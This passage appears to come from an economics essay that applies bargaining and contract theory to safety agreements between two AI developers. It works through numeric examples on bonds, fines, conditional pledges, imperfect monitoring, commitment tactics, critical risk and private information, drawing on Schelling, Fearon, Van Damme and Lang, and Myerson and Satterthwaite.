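The bond has to cover only 1 of the gain of 4, because the prospect of breakdown already offsets the other 3 for B. Watson (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, observes that almost all contracts rely on both self-enforcement and external enforcement. Here external enforcement has to provide only a quarter of the deterrent.

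B must get the bond back if it complies. If B paid 1 at the start and could never recover it, B would lose the money whether or not it cheated, so the payment would not affect its later choices.

Who receives a forfeited bond also matters. Giving it to A would compensate A for being cheated, but it would also give A a reason to accuse B falsely. Suppose the third party believes whatever A reports. A could then race, claim that B had cheated and collect the bond. A would gain 4 plus the bond and lose 8 from the breakdown, so it would come out ahead if the bond were above 4. If the money went to a charity, A would have no such motive.

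Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, calls such safeguards "hostages". He distinguishes commitments, which are reciprocal acts to protect a relationship, from threats, which are unilateral attempts to gain an advantage. Both mainly involve specialised investments that are hard to reverse. A hostage can be a valuable asset that its owner would lose in a breakdown, such as a laboratory that B builds to work with A and cannot easily use for anything else.

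Suppose such an investment lowers B's breakdown payoff from 7 to 6 and changes nothing else. Without any payment from A, B would now lose 4 from breakdown, just enough to make its promise credible. But the investment also weakens B's bargaining position. The Nash solution now gives A 8 and B 12, so the predicted payment per period falls from 2.5 to 2. A is willing to keep making this payment even at the end of the period, though it would not have honoured a payment of 2.5.

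### What a conditional pledge can do

A can promise to hold back only as long as B does. Keeping the agreement is worth 20 to B. If A held back unconditionally, B could race and earn 14 per period, which is worth 28. Under the conditional promise, racing earns B 14 once and 7 per period afterwards, which is worth 21. The condition therefore cuts B's gain from cheating from 8 to 1, but B still cheats because the gain is positive.

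The same pledge from B would stop A from cheating, because A would suffer much more from B's response. A conditional pledge deters only a rival that fears the race its cheating would set off. The pledge also limits the loss to the party making it, since B could exploit A for only one period instead of forever, but that's not enough to make A's pledge worthwhile. Holding back once and then racing would earn A 0 followed by 2 per period, worth 2 in total, while racing from the start is worth 4.

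B loses too little in a breakdown for the condition alone to deter it from cheating, so A may do better to add a payment. If A promises to hold back and pay B 1 at the end of each period, as long as B holds back too, B gets 22 for complying and 21 for cheating.

If two developers have each promised to slow down only when the other does, both can continue at full speed without breaking their word. For the slowdown to begin, someone has to arrange a common starting date or one developer has to go first.

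A pledge to hold back only if named rivals do the same is safer for its maker when the list of rivals is longer, but also easier to escape. In the model in *Endogenous cartel formation with heterogeneous firms* (Bos and Harrington, 2010), a sufficiently small firm does not belong to any stable cartel. The largest firms can form one without it, while the outsiders charge less and sell all they can produce. If the larger firms had made their restraint depend on every firm in the market, the small firms' refusal would have released them from it. A pledge may therefore work better if it names only the rivals whose racing would make its maker lose too much by holding back.

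### Would A really end the agreement?

All these calculations rely on permanent breakdown after a breach. Suppose the developers have agreed on a payment of 1, so A earns 9 and B earns 11. If B breaks the agreement, B loses 4 per period from the breakdown and A loses 7. Since A loses more than B from this punishment, it might not continue it forever.

A has good reason to race while B is racing, since it would otherwise get nothing. But both would be better off if they stopped racing and returned to the agreement. If they expect to do so after one period of racing, B would gain 3 by cheating and later lose 4, which is worth only 2 today. A would gain 5 and take a later loss worth 3.5 today. Both would therefore cheat, and the agreement would fail because they expected to resume it so soon.

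In 1994, Scott Barrett found a related problem in models of environmental treaties. A treaty in these models can keep many members only when full cooperation would bring them little more than acting alone. When cooperation is very valuable, the remaining members lose too much by withholding it from a country that leaves.

One answer is to make the offender pay for peace. Suppose that after a breach both race until the offender has paid a fine, and then the agreement resumes. With a payment of 1 per period and a fine of 7 for B, the numbers work out as follows:

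- If B complies throughout, it gets 22. If it cheats and pays the fine in the next period, it gets 21.5.
- Once B has cheated, paying the fine and resuming the agreement is worth 15 to it. Racing forever is worth 14.
- A gets 18 from then on if it forgives B for nothing, and 25 if it collects the fine first.

A therefore prefers collecting the fine to forgiving B, and B prefers paying it to permanent breakdown. A fine of 12 works the same way if A is the offender. Fines leave the range of workable payments unchanged, at 0.5 to 2. They therefore deter as strongly as the threat of permanent breakdown, without the parties having to go through one.

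This reply depends on A's resolve to hold out for the full fine. A loses 7 in each period it waits, so B may offer 3 and hope that A takes it. If the two bargained again after every breach without regard to who had cheated, they would return to the old terms and the cheater would lose almost nothing. Watson's survey covers different assumptions about how actively the parties renegotiate, because this affects what they can enforce.

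The offender can also make amends without money. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state caught violating an AI agreement could temporarily accept more intrusive inspections. They think recovery is possible if the violation has not given the offender too large an advantage, but they point out that discovering one secret data centre would make other parties wonder whether there were more.

Someone other than the injured party can punish a broken promise. In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, a broker arranges deals between AI labs and charges them a fee. Two labs that have met through the broker could make their next deal without it and save the fee. The broker can deter this by threatening to exclude them from future deals, if each lab's half of the fee is smaller than the discounted value of the deals it would miss. According to the paper, this condition should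 hold comfortably when there are only a few labs, because they are nearly certain to deal with each other again and violations are easy to notice. The other labs would also have to refuse to deal with the offenders.

### Missed breaches and false alarms

So far, each developer has seen at the end of the period exactly what the other did. Suppose instead that A notices only half of B's breaches. This halves B's expected loss from cheating, so a bond of 1 no longer deters it. B gains 4 by cheating and has an even chance of losing the bond plus 3 in later earnings, so the bond must rise to 5. A should not be able to collect a bond that size just by claiming that B cheated, since any bond over 4 would tempt A to cheat and blame B.

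Delay also weakens deterrence, because the offender keeps its gains for longer and the punishment starts later. In Aarne and Petrie's model, slow detection lets the offender build a lead before the other side responds, which raises the offender's chance of winning the race.

A party may also wrongly conclude that the other has cheated. Suppose that in 10 percent of periods, just after A pays, a false alarm convinces A that B has cheated, and that any alarm leads to permanent breakdown. The agreement then lasts ten periods on average even if both always comply. Because a shorter agreement is worth less, both are more tempted to break it. B now needs a payment of at least 0.85, up from 0.5, and A will pay at most 1.4, down from 2. If false alarms occurred in more than about 16 percent of periods, no payment would satisfy both.

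In Green and Porter's 1984 model of cartels, firms see the market price but not their rivals' output, so they cannot tell whether a low price comes from cheating or weak demand. They respond to low prices with price wars, even when nobody has cheated. Demougin and Fishman's *Efficient budget balancing cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* modifies this kind of model by letting the firms compensate each other. Unlike a price war, which destroys profits for all the firms, these payments only move money between them. Under a technical assumption about the market, the firms can then achieve the efficient outcome.

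If false alarms occurred in 20 percent of periods, the threat of permanent breakdown could not sustain the agreement between A and B. But a payment of 1.5 per period and a fine of 7 for B would still sustain it. B would sometimes pay the fine for a breach it had not committed, at an average cost of 1.4 per period, but it would still prefer keeping the agreement to cheating or leaving.

The remaining danger is that A, which would profit from every false alarm, might invent them. Some cartels avoided this problem by basing compensation on public sales figures. *Collusion under monitoring of sales* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2007) studies markets in which each firm's prices are secret but its sales are public, as in the lysine and vitamin cartels. It shows that punishing all firms alike cannot sustain any collusion in its model, but an agreement can hold if firms that sell more than their quotas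 compensate those that sell less. Because everyone can see the sales figures, a firm cannot collect compensation by inventing a rival's breach.

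## When a threat to walk away is believed

Suppose A and B have not yet agreed on terms. Each demands 12 of the 20, offers the other 8, and says it will walk away rather than take less. Walking away would leave A with 2, which is 6 less than the 8 it could have. It would leave B with 7, only 1 less. Neither threat is credible as it stands, because both would do better to take the 8. But a revocation cost of slightly more than 1 would make B's threat credible, while A would need one of more than 6. (These figures are for a single period. If the deal and the breakdown both lasted forever, all of them would double and the comparison would stay the same.)

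### Tying one's own hands

Schelling observed in 1956 that in bargaining "weakness is often strength", as when a house buyer has made a bet that keeps him from paying more. He compared this to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance". If one driver speeds up until he can no longer stop, and the other sees it, only the other can still prevent the crash, so he has to give way.

His essay describes several other ways to lose the ability to retreat. The house buyer could send an agent whose board has authorised no more than $16,000 and cannot legally meet again for months. Union leaders who want $2 an hour, and expect an offer of $1.60, can persuade their members that only incompetent negotiators would settle for much less than $2, so that giving in would lose the leaders their own positions. A union that deals with many employers can also argue that a concession to one would weaken it against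 all the others, an argument unavailable to an employer with a single plant. Demanding a principle instead of a number also helps. Nobody would believe that a union could not go below $2.07½, but it might stake its reputation on "cost-of-living increases".

The party with more to lose from breakdown may be better placed to use these tactics. A developer that has recruited its staff and customers by promising caution could lose a great deal by dropping a safety demand. If A would lose more than 6 this way, its threat to walk away would become credible despite its weak position.

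The other side can respond by making it easier for the party that made the threat to back down. Schelling suggests keeping the talks secret, or adding new subjects until nobody can compare the outcome with the original demand. The other side can also supply an excuse. If A has publicly insisted on "adequate testing", B can propose a lenient definition of "adequate" that lets A claim it got what it asked for.

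When either party can bind itself instantly and visibly, the first to do so wins. Schelling then imagines that the parties bargain by letter. Each party is bound as soon as it signs a commitment, but the other learns of it only when the letter arrives. Both may sign incompatible commitments before either letter arrives, and then there is no deal.

### When both sides try it

Vincent Crawford modeled this danger formally in 1982, and *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) simplifies his model. Both parties announce demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each party learns its own cost of revoking its demand, but not the other's, and decides whether to stand firm or accept the other's offer. That cost is either zero or so high that the party will not back down. If both back down, each gets what the other offered plus half of what remains.

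Suppose that 20 is at stake, breakdown pays nothing, and each party has a 30 percent chance of being stuck with its demand because the cost of backing down is prohibitive. An equal split would not last. If B asked for 10, A could ask for 13 and expect about 10.5. A would get 11.5 from a compromise if both were free to back down, 13 if only A was stuck, 10 if only B was stuck, and nothing if both were. B has the same temptation. In one equilibrium both ask for 13, each gambling that it will be stuck and its opponent will not. Each then expects only 9.1, because there is a 9 percent chance that neither can back down. Dutta proves that whenever the chance of a prohibitive cost is below one half, every equilibrium involves some risk of breakdown.

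Dutta finds that the risk of breakdown can disappear under different assumptions about the costs of backing down. Suppose these costs can take intermediate values, and both parties learn them almost exactly before deciding whether to back down. If both then face the same uncertain cost, the talks never fail. A party that demands more leaves its opponent less to gain by accepting, so the opponent stands firm and the party that demanded more has to back down. Each party therefore wants to make the smaller demand. Dutta's example is Anna Hazare's anti-corruption campaign in India, where the government backed down after rallies and opinion polls quickly showed how much each side would lose by retreating.

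Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a bleaker result in 2008. In their model, each party chooses before the talks whether to stay flexible or try to commit itself to a share of the surplus. Trying slightly reduces its payoff, and both parties know the chance of success, which does not depend on how much a party demands. In equilibrium, both try to commit to taking the entire surplus.

Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, restates the argument for commitments that are certain to hold. If two flexible parties would split the 20 equally, committing to 10 is pointless, because a flexible party does at least as well and avoids the cost of committing. Anyone who commits must therefore be asking for more than 10. One alternative to committing to 15 is a gamble: committing to 20 with a probability of 75 percent and otherwise staying flexible. Against a flexible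 opponent, the gamble earns 17.5 on average, which is more than 15. Against a committed opponent, committing to 15 earns nothing, so the gamble does at least as well. The same reasoning rules out every demand except the whole 20.

If attempts to commit sometimes fail, neither party wants to stay flexible. Suppose that attempts succeed 80 percent of the time, and that B tries to commit to taking the entire surplus. A expects 2 if it stays flexible and 3.6 if it also tries to commit. Both therefore try, and the talks fail 64 percent of the time. A's large breakdown loss does not deter it, because giving in to B's demand would leave A with no more than its breakdown payoff.

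This clash depends on commitments that last. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, Miettinen and Perea (2015) assume that commitments expire after every round, as when each delegation goes home for new instructions. The parties then agree at once. The first proposer doesn't commit, which saves the cost of doing so, and the responder commits to the most that the proposer would still grant. With a discount factor of 0.9 per round, many rounds and negligible commitment costs, the responder gets about 10.5 of the 20, which is what the proposer would get if neither could commit.

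Pei shows that precedent can also keep parties from making incompatible commitments. In his model, two identical parties divide a new surplus every period, and both know all past deals. Each either stays flexible or pays a small cost to commit to demanding at least half. Incompatible commitments destroy that period's surplus. If both stay flexible, they repeat the last successful division, so a party that gives in during one period starts the next from a worse position.

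If both parties are patient and the burden of committing is small, there are equilibria in which both commit to an equal split in almost every period. A party that stayed flexible would avoid the burden but invite the other to take everything and make that the precedent. Demanding everything would usually lead to a clash, because the other party is nearly always committed to its half. The result relies on past deals setting the status quo. When something outside the parties' control sets it, they again either commit to demanding everything or don't commit at all. Pei proves only that the fair equilibria exist. Because the parties in his model are identical, it remains unclear whether B would settle for half when it loses so little from breakdown.

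### When a larger retreat costs more

A politician who gives up a small part of a demand usually suffers less than one who gives up all of it. Abhinay Muthoo modeled this in 1996. In his model, both parties announce demands simultaneously and then bargain over the final terms. Each incurs an extra penalty for every unit by which it falls short of its demand, and both know the size of these penalties. The party with the higher penalty per unit gets more, and they agree without either incurring a penalty.

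Suppose retreating carries a penalty of 3 per unit for A and 1 for B. Counting the unit itself, A then loses 4 for each unit it gives up and B loses 2. If the final bargaining follows the Nash solution, they divide the gain of 11 in the same ratio, 4 to 2. A ends up with about 9.3 and B with 10.7, instead of the 7.5 and 12.5 they would get from an equal split of the gain. If the penalties were reversed, A would get only 5.7. A party with much to lose from breakdown can therefore increase its share by raising its own penalty for retreating.

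Dutta's later model of costly concessions models the bargaining itself instead of borrowing a rule for the final stage. In every round, both parties announce demands. If these are incompatible, each party either stands firm or accepts the other's offer. Accepting carries a cost proportional to the gap between the demands. If both stand firm, they try again in the next round, when an agreement is worth less because of the delay. All of this is common knowledge. If the parties can always coordinate on a better outcome when one is available, they agree in the first round.

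In this model, a bargainer has reason to make moderate demands, since the opponent would lose too much by accepting an extreme one. If A's cost is 3 per unit, B's is 1, and they are equally patient, A can get anything between 60 and 80 percent of the total. If both costs are ten times higher, the range narrows to between 73 and 76 percent. As the costs grow further, A's share approaches 75 percent, which gives the two shares the same 3-to-1 ratio as the costs. Greater patience also increases a party's share.

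A party that cares more about the outcome gets a smaller share in the limit of very high concession costs. In one of Dutta's examples, two people with equal concession costs divide 100 chips, which the first can exchange for $3 each and the second for $1 each. The first gets 25 chips and the second gets 75, whereas the Nash solution would give them 50 each. Concession costs depend on the number of chips conceded, not their value, so the first person has three times as much to gain from each chip but faces the same cost of retreat.

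In this model, a party incurs a penalty for accepting its opponent's offer but not for lowering its own demand in a later round. Dutta sees a similar pattern in the 1980s talks between Canada and the United States over Arctic waters. Canada's public claim to sovereignty left it little room to compromise. In a later round, its negotiators sidestepped the issue, in effect retreating, without facing the same constraint.

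Even a threat that few people believe may affect the terms. On 15 May 2015 the Greek prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, said there was no chance that his government would back down on pensions and labour rules. On 13 July he signed a preliminary agreement that included pension cuts and labour market liberalisation, in return for an €86 billion rescue package. Tatur, in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, asks why leaders bother with such announcements. In his basic model, each party has only a small chance of being stuck with its demand, and if both are free to retreat, they settle between their two demands. If they are equally good at haggling, they divide the gains roughly in proportion to their chances of being stuck. If A were three times as likely as B to be stuck, A would get about 10.25 and B about 9.75. Tatur points out that Crawford fixed the compromise in advance, so Crawford's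 model explains why talks fail but explains little about who gets more.

### Critical risk

How much risk should a party run before it gives in? The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed a measure in 1930, and Daniel Ellsberg later called it the critical risk. It is the highest chance of breakdown that a party would accept rather than concede:

critical risk = (own demand − other's offer) / (own demand − own breakdown payoff).

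In the dispute over 12 and 8, the critical risk is (12 − 8) / (12 − 2) = 4/10 for A and (12 − 8) / (12 − 7) = 4/5 for B. A would hold out only if it thought the chance of B standing firm was below 40 percent, while B would hold out at a risk of up to 80 percent. Under Zeuthen's rule, the party with the lower critical risk concedes first, so A yields.

B's advantage has a limit. If B demanded 15 and A asked for only 7.5, A's critical risk would be 45 percent and B's 31 percent, so B would have to yield. If both start with extreme demands and whichever party has the lower critical risk at each step makes a small concession, they end up at the Nash solution, with 7.5 for A and 12.5 for B.

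A party's decision should depend on the risk it actually faces, but Zeuthen's rule leaves this out. If A thought there was only a 30 percent chance that B would stand firm, A would hold out even though B's critical risk is higher. Crawford's idea of uncertain revocation costs fills part of this gap. Suppose both have demanded 12 and each has an even chance of being unable to retreat. A then faces at least a 50 percent chance that B will stand firm, so A gives way if it can. B knows this and so sees only a 50 percent chance that A will stand firm, which leads B to hold out even when it is free to retreat. The talks therefore fail whenever A cannot retreat. A's expected payoff is only 5, less than the 8 it could have taken at the start.

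A revocation cost raises A's critical risk because it makes conceding less attractive. If the cost is 4, conceding leaves A with 4 instead of 8, and its critical risk rises to 8/10, the same as B's.

### Threats that leave something to chance

A party that cannot credibly threaten certain breakdown may be able to threaten a chance of it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) imagines two people in a rowing boat. If one says "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", the other will not believe it. But if the first starts rocking the boat so that it might capsize, the other has a reason to row.

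Saying that one *may* carry out a threat normally weakens it by admitting that one still has a choice. The threat in the boat works anyway because nobody fully controls whether the boat capsizes. Schelling applied this to the Cold War. The Soviet Union might doubt that the United States would deliberately start a nuclear war over a small attack in Europe, but it would be less confident that both sides could keep a limited war there under control.

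He also worked out how large the risk has to be. Let X be what the target would lose if the threat were carried out, divided by what it would gain by defying the threat unharmed. The target gives in if the risk is greater than

1 / (1 + X).

By refusing B's offer, A could gain 4 (12 instead of 8) or lose 6 (2 instead of 8). X is therefore 6/4, or 1.5, and the required risk is 40 percent, the same as A's critical risk. The formula likewise gives 80 percent for B.

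The developer making a threat has to consider its own loss too, because the other might not respond. The other might misunderstand the threat, for instance, or have already committed itself. A successful threat is worth 4 to either developer. A failed threat by A carries an 80 percent chance that A loses 6, and one by B carries a 40 percent chance that B loses 1. A's threat is therefore worth making only if the chance that B will ignore it is below about 45 percent, while B's is worth making if the chance that A will ignore it is below about 91 percent. B's threshold is higher because B can persuade A with a smaller risk of breakdown and loses less if breakdown happens.

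It is harder to force someone to act than to stop them from acting. A driver who has parked across a road can leave the other driver to decide whether to collide. Someone who wants the parked car to move has to start something dangerous and keep it going until the parked driver complies, so the danger begins before that driver has had time to respond. In Schelling's example, a driver speeds up to make an armed hitchhiker throw his gun out of the window, and they may crash while the hitchhiker is still deciding.

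### A developer that threatens to race

Suppose B says it will race unless A accepts B's safety terms. If A refuses, B can either race or stay in a laxer agreement on A's terms. If that agreement is worth 5 per period to B and racing is worth 7, the threat is credible, ignoring the risk of a disaster.

Now suppose that the chance of a disaster in the period is 1 percent under the laxer agreement and 5 percent in a race, and that a disaster would cost B an amount D. Racing is worth 7 − 0.05D and staying is worth 5 − 0.01D, so B would rather stay if D is more than 50. In general, the threat is empty when

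extra chance of disaster × own loss from disaster > gain from racing.

Only the extra risk counts, because B faces the 1 percent risk even if it stays. If B's only loss from a disaster were later earnings of 7 per period, D would be 7 at a discount factor of 0.5 and 63 at a discount factor of 0.9. The threat would be credible only in the first case, so a developer that cares more about its future may find it harder to threaten a race credibly. Any concern for the public would raise D further.

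The more a developer fears a disaster, the more it wants safety terms, but the less believable its threat to start a race unless rivals accept them. A developer with little fear of disaster can make the threat credibly, but its rivals may then suspect that its safety terms are meant to slow them down.

B could still try to create a small chance of a race, perhaps by starting a limited build-up that might provoke A or be hard to stop. Suppose that, in the original dispute over 12 and 8, a race would expose both developers to the same expected harm from a disaster, in addition to lowering their earnings. The table shows each developer's critical risk and the revocation cost above which its threat of certain breakdown becomes credible.

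| Expected harm to each | A's critical risk | B's critical risk | Revocation cost A needs | Revocation cost B needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 80% | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 27% | 40% | 11 | 6 |
| 20 | 13% | 16% | 26 | 21 |
| 50 | 7% | 7% | 56 | 51 |

As the shared harm grows, a threat of certain breakdown becomes much harder to make credible, but a small chance of breakdown is enough to sway either developer. B's commercial advantage also matters less. With an expected harm of 50, the developers' critical risks are almost equal, even though B would still earn 5 more than A in a race without a disaster.

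If the harm fell on B alone, B would have the lower critical risk once the harm exceeded 5, and would yield first. A difference in beliefs has a similar effect. Suppose B expects a harm of 20 from a race and A expects none. B's critical risk is then 16 percent, while A's is still 40 percent. To make A yield, B would have to create a 40 percent chance of a race in which B expects to lose 21. The threat would be worth making only if the chance of A ignoring it were below about 32 percent, compared with 91 percent if B did not fear disaster.

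## When losses from breakdown are private information

So far, A and B have known each other's breakdown payoffs. Suppose instead that B thinks A would get either 2 or 5 in a breakdown, and only A knows which. Everyone still knows that B would get 7 and that an agreement yields 20 per period. We again assume that the developers can pay each other and will keep any agreement they sign.

Game theorists call each possible value of a party's private information a type. Here A's weak type gets a payoff of 2 if the talks break down, and its strong type gets 5. The strong type loses less from breakdown.

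### A single offer

Let B make one offer, which A can accept or refuse. Both types would accept 5, which leaves B with 15. Only the weak type would accept 2, which leaves B with 18. If q is the chance that A is weak, an offer of 2 earns B on average

18q + 7(1 − q) = 7 + 11q.

This is more than 15 if q is above 8/11, or about 73 percent. In that case, B offers 2. If A is strong, it refuses, and the two earn 12 in total instead of 20.

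If q is 80 percent, the low offer earns B 15.8 on average, so B takes this risk to gain only 0.8 over the safe offer. Compared with the safe offer, the weak type of A gets 3 less, and the two developers' combined payoff is 1.6 lower on average.

The 8 in the threshold is what A and B jointly gain by agreeing when A is strong, and the 11 is their joint gain when A is weak. *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay, 2013) derives the same ratio for two countries on the verge of war. B is more willing to risk breakdown by making the low offer when it has little to gain from agreeing with the strong type. If the strong type's breakdown payoff were 11, the joint gain from that agreement would be only 2, and B would make the low offer whenever q was above 2/11.

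B's uncertainty doesn't always lead it to make an offer that A might refuse. Suppose B thinks A's breakdown payoff is equally likely to be anything from 2 up to some maximum. If the maximum is 7.5 or less, B does best to offer the maximum, and A always accepts. If the maximum is 12, B does best to offer 7.5, and A refuses 45 percent of the time.

The outcome also depends on who makes the offer. If A made it, A would demand 13 whatever its type, because it knows B will accept 7. The talks would never fail, and A's private information would not affect the terms.

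### Why A cannot just tell B

The political scientist Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why states fight when war leaves both worse off than some settlement would. In his example, two states dispute $100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting costs each $20. Each can therefore expect $30 from war on average, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than $30.

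A common explanation was that wars start when both sides expect to win. If each state were certain of victory, each would value war at $80, and no division of $100 could satisfy both. Fearon points out that rational leaders can disagree about who would win only if each knows something the other doesn't, because leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate. War can also occur when they agree about relative strength but one is unsure how much the other minds the costs of fighting, which is B's problem with A.

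Private information alone is not enough to explain a war, because the states could share it. Fearon argues that each has an incentive to misrepresent what it knows. A would like B to offer 5 instead of 2. If B believed A's claim to be strong, a weak A would make that claim too, so B learns nothing from it. Fearon proves that when a state loses nothing by making an announcement, the announcement changes neither the other side's demand nor the overall risk of war, as long as the side making the demand doesn't choose it at random. He suspected that this condition was unnecessary but could not prove it. An announcement can be informative if the state loses something by making it.

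On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

States may also hide their strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about its own largely untested army. It could not convince the Russians of its strength by praising its troops, and revealing how it planned to win might have made the plan fail.

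Fearon's evidence is stronger for uncertainty about willingness to fight than for uncertainty about military strength. He knew of no clear case in which leaders lowered their estimate of their own chance of winning because the other side stood firm in a crisis, although they often revised their view of its resolve. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post, applies his theory to states competing to build superintelligent AI. It puts more weight on his other explanation for war, that states cannot trust each other to keep a deal.

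### If agreement is certain, private losses do not count

B could avoid any risk of breakdown by offering A 5 or more. But then both types of A would get the same offer, whereas the Nash solution would give the strong type 9 and the weak type 7.5. Could a more elaborate procedure give the strong type more and still always end in agreement?

Van Damme and Lang prove that it could not, under these conditions:

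- There are two parties, and each has a finite number of types.
- Each party alone knows its own breakdown payoff. Everything else is common knowledge, including what each agreement is worth to each party.
- Both know that breakdown is inefficient, meaning that whatever the private payoffs are, some agreement would be better for both.
- The Pareto frontier is a straight line. This frontier consists of the agreements that neither party could improve on without hurting the other. In the running example, it contains every division of the 20.
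- Every combination of types has some chance of occurring.

If the parties then always reach an agreement on the frontier, a party that knows its own breakdown payoff but not the other's has the same expected payoff whatever its type. The terms may still vary from case to case, as long as they average out to the same amount for each type.

The proof is short if the two parties' types are independent, so that A can't infer anything about B's type from its own. Suppose A would get an average share of 7.5 by claiming to be weak and 9 by claiming to be strong. Because the talks never fail, A never receives its breakdown payoff, so both types of A care only about the share and would claim to be strong. The two claims can therefore attract different types only if they lead to the same average share. This argument works for a frontier of any shape and for any number of parties.

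Van Damme and Lang illustrate the result with two people who must decide which of them gets a dollar they cannot divide. If they fail to agree, each gets 25 cents. When attitudes to risk are known, bargaining theory predicts that the more risk-averse person will have the larger chance of winning, because breakdown is the safe outcome here and that person minds it less. But suppose their attitudes to risk are private, and each knows only that the other would rather toss a coin than take the 25 cents. If they are in symmetric positions and always agree, they have to toss the coin, however much either dislikes risk.

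### When one party's type is a clue to the other's

Suppose A tends to be strong when B is weak, perhaps because they compete for the same customers. A weak B then has some reason to believe A's claim to be strong. Van Damme and Lang's theorem rules out terms that respond to A's type even in this case, although they thought such terms were intuitively possible.

The proof treats the procedure as a game in which each developer picks a type to report. The shares add up to 20 for every pair of reports, so one developer's gain is the other's loss. In such a game, each side has a guaranteed share, the most it can secure on average whatever the other reports, though it may have to choose its own report at random to do so. The two guaranteed shares also add up to 20.

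Suppose that every type does best by reporting honestly. No type can expect less than its side's guaranteed share, since it could secure that amount by not reporting honestly. If some type of A expected more, A's average across its types would exceed A's guaranteed share, leaving B with less than its own on average. This is impossible because B can always secure its guaranteed share. Every type therefore expects exactly its side's guaranteed share. Van Damme and Lang add that if the two parties have equally many types, and each type's beliefs about the other party are sufficiently distinct, even the realised payoffs must be constant.

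The condition that every combination of types can occur is essential, because without it the terms can depend on private information even if the talks never fail. Suppose both developers know that one of them is strong and would get 7 in a breakdown, while the other is weak and would get 2, but each observes only its own payoff. They could agree that if only one claims to be strong, it gets 12.5 and the other gets 7.5, and that if their claims match, the talks fail. A weak developer that claimed to be strong would cause a breakdown and get 2 instead of 7.5, so it tells the truth.

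This scheme nearly survives when the excluded combinations are possible. If there were a 1 percent chance that both developers were strong and a 1 percent chance that both were weak, developers would still do better by being honest. The talks would fail only 2 percent of the time, and a strong developer would expect about 12.4 and a weak one about 7.4. The theorem therefore applies only to agreements that are completely certain. When types are closely linked, a tiny risk of breakdown can make the terms very responsive to them.

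Van Damme and Lang find such near-efficient schemes unsatisfactory because the parties would not let the talks fail. If both developers claimed to be strong, each would see that they could still divide 20 instead of taking 14 between them. They might settle on 10 each. A weak developer would then get 10 by claiming to be strong and 7.5 by being honest, so the scheme would collapse.

### Curved frontiers and third parties

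The frontier is curved when the parties cannot transfer value to each other without waste. This happens if A has no money to offer and can compensate B only by letting B race alone. The result still holds for a curved frontier if the types are independent or if one party has at most two types. Van Damme and Lang found an exception in which each party has three types.

In one example, either one party takes everything, which is worth 1 to it and 0 to the other, or they compromise, which is worth 0.7 to each. If one party is strong, the other is almost certainly weak. A party that claims to be strong must also pick one of two labels. If both claim to be strong, one of them takes everything, and which one depends on whether their labels match. If only one claims to be strong, it gets 0.75 on average and the other gets about 0.58.

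A weak party that falsely claimed to be strong would almost certainly face a strong opponent and get only 0.5 on average from the contest over labels, so it reports honestly. The contest gives both parties less on average than the compromise would have, but its outcome is still on the frontier because any concession would leave the winner worse off. A gamble of this kind can deter false claims without a breakdown, but not on a straight frontier, where the shares would always average half of the same total.

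The result for correlated types also fails with three or more parties. Three or more developers might therefore be able to respond to private information in ways that two could not.

### When breakdown may be the better outcome

In the running example, A and B both know that they should agree. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) studies a buyer and a seller who do not know whether they should trade, because the seller may value the object more than the buyer does. If their valuations are private and independent, and the ranges of possible valuations overlap, any procedure that ensures they trade exactly when they should must force someone to take part at an expected loss or use outside money.

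If a buyer's and a seller's valuations are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best possible procedure lets them trade only if the buyer values the object at least 0.25 more than the seller does. They can achieve this by naming prices at the same time and trading halfway between the two if the buyer's price is higher. The seller then exaggerates and the buyer understates, so a seller who values the object at 0.4 asks for about 0.52, a buyer who values it at 0.6 offers about 0.48, and they miss a gain of 0.2. According to *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000), the two traders lose 16 percent of the possible gains on average because of private information.

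The same problem would arise for A and B if both breakdown payoffs were private and their sum could be above or below 20. Sometimes the two would earn more by racing, and because neither could be sure whether this was such a case, they would miss some agreements that would have benefited both. What is best for the developers may still be bad for everybody else. Ausubel and colleagues note that a fixed price solves the problem if both parties know that they gain by agreeing. In the running example, any fixed share for A between 5 and 13 would work.

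The impossibility result assumes that valuations can fall anywhere within their ranges. Without this assumption, trade can be efficient. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller values the object at either 1 or 4, the buyer values it at either 0 or 3, and a fixed price of 2 leads to trade exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that efficient trade is also possible if the object's value to a trader depends on how much money the trader has, and private information doesn't affect the traders' preferences too strongly.

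### Secrets that affect both sides

A's payoff from breakdown might depend on something that also matters to B, such as the quality of a model A has not released. Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), find that private information about relative strength is harder to deal with than private information about the costs of conflict.

Suppose that A and B are each equally likely to have a good or a poor unreleased model. If their models were equally good, each would earn 9 in a race. If one had the better model, it would earn 13 and the other 5. Either way, they would earn a total of 18 from a race, which is 2 less than from an agreement.

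A developer with a good model expects 11 from a race, because it has an even chance of meeting an equal or a weaker rival. If agreement were certain, a developer with a poor model would have to expect as much as one with a good model, as explained earlier. Each developer would then need an expected share of at least 11. That makes at least 22 in total, but they have only 20 to divide, so no procedure can rule out breakdown, even though both know that racing is wasteful.

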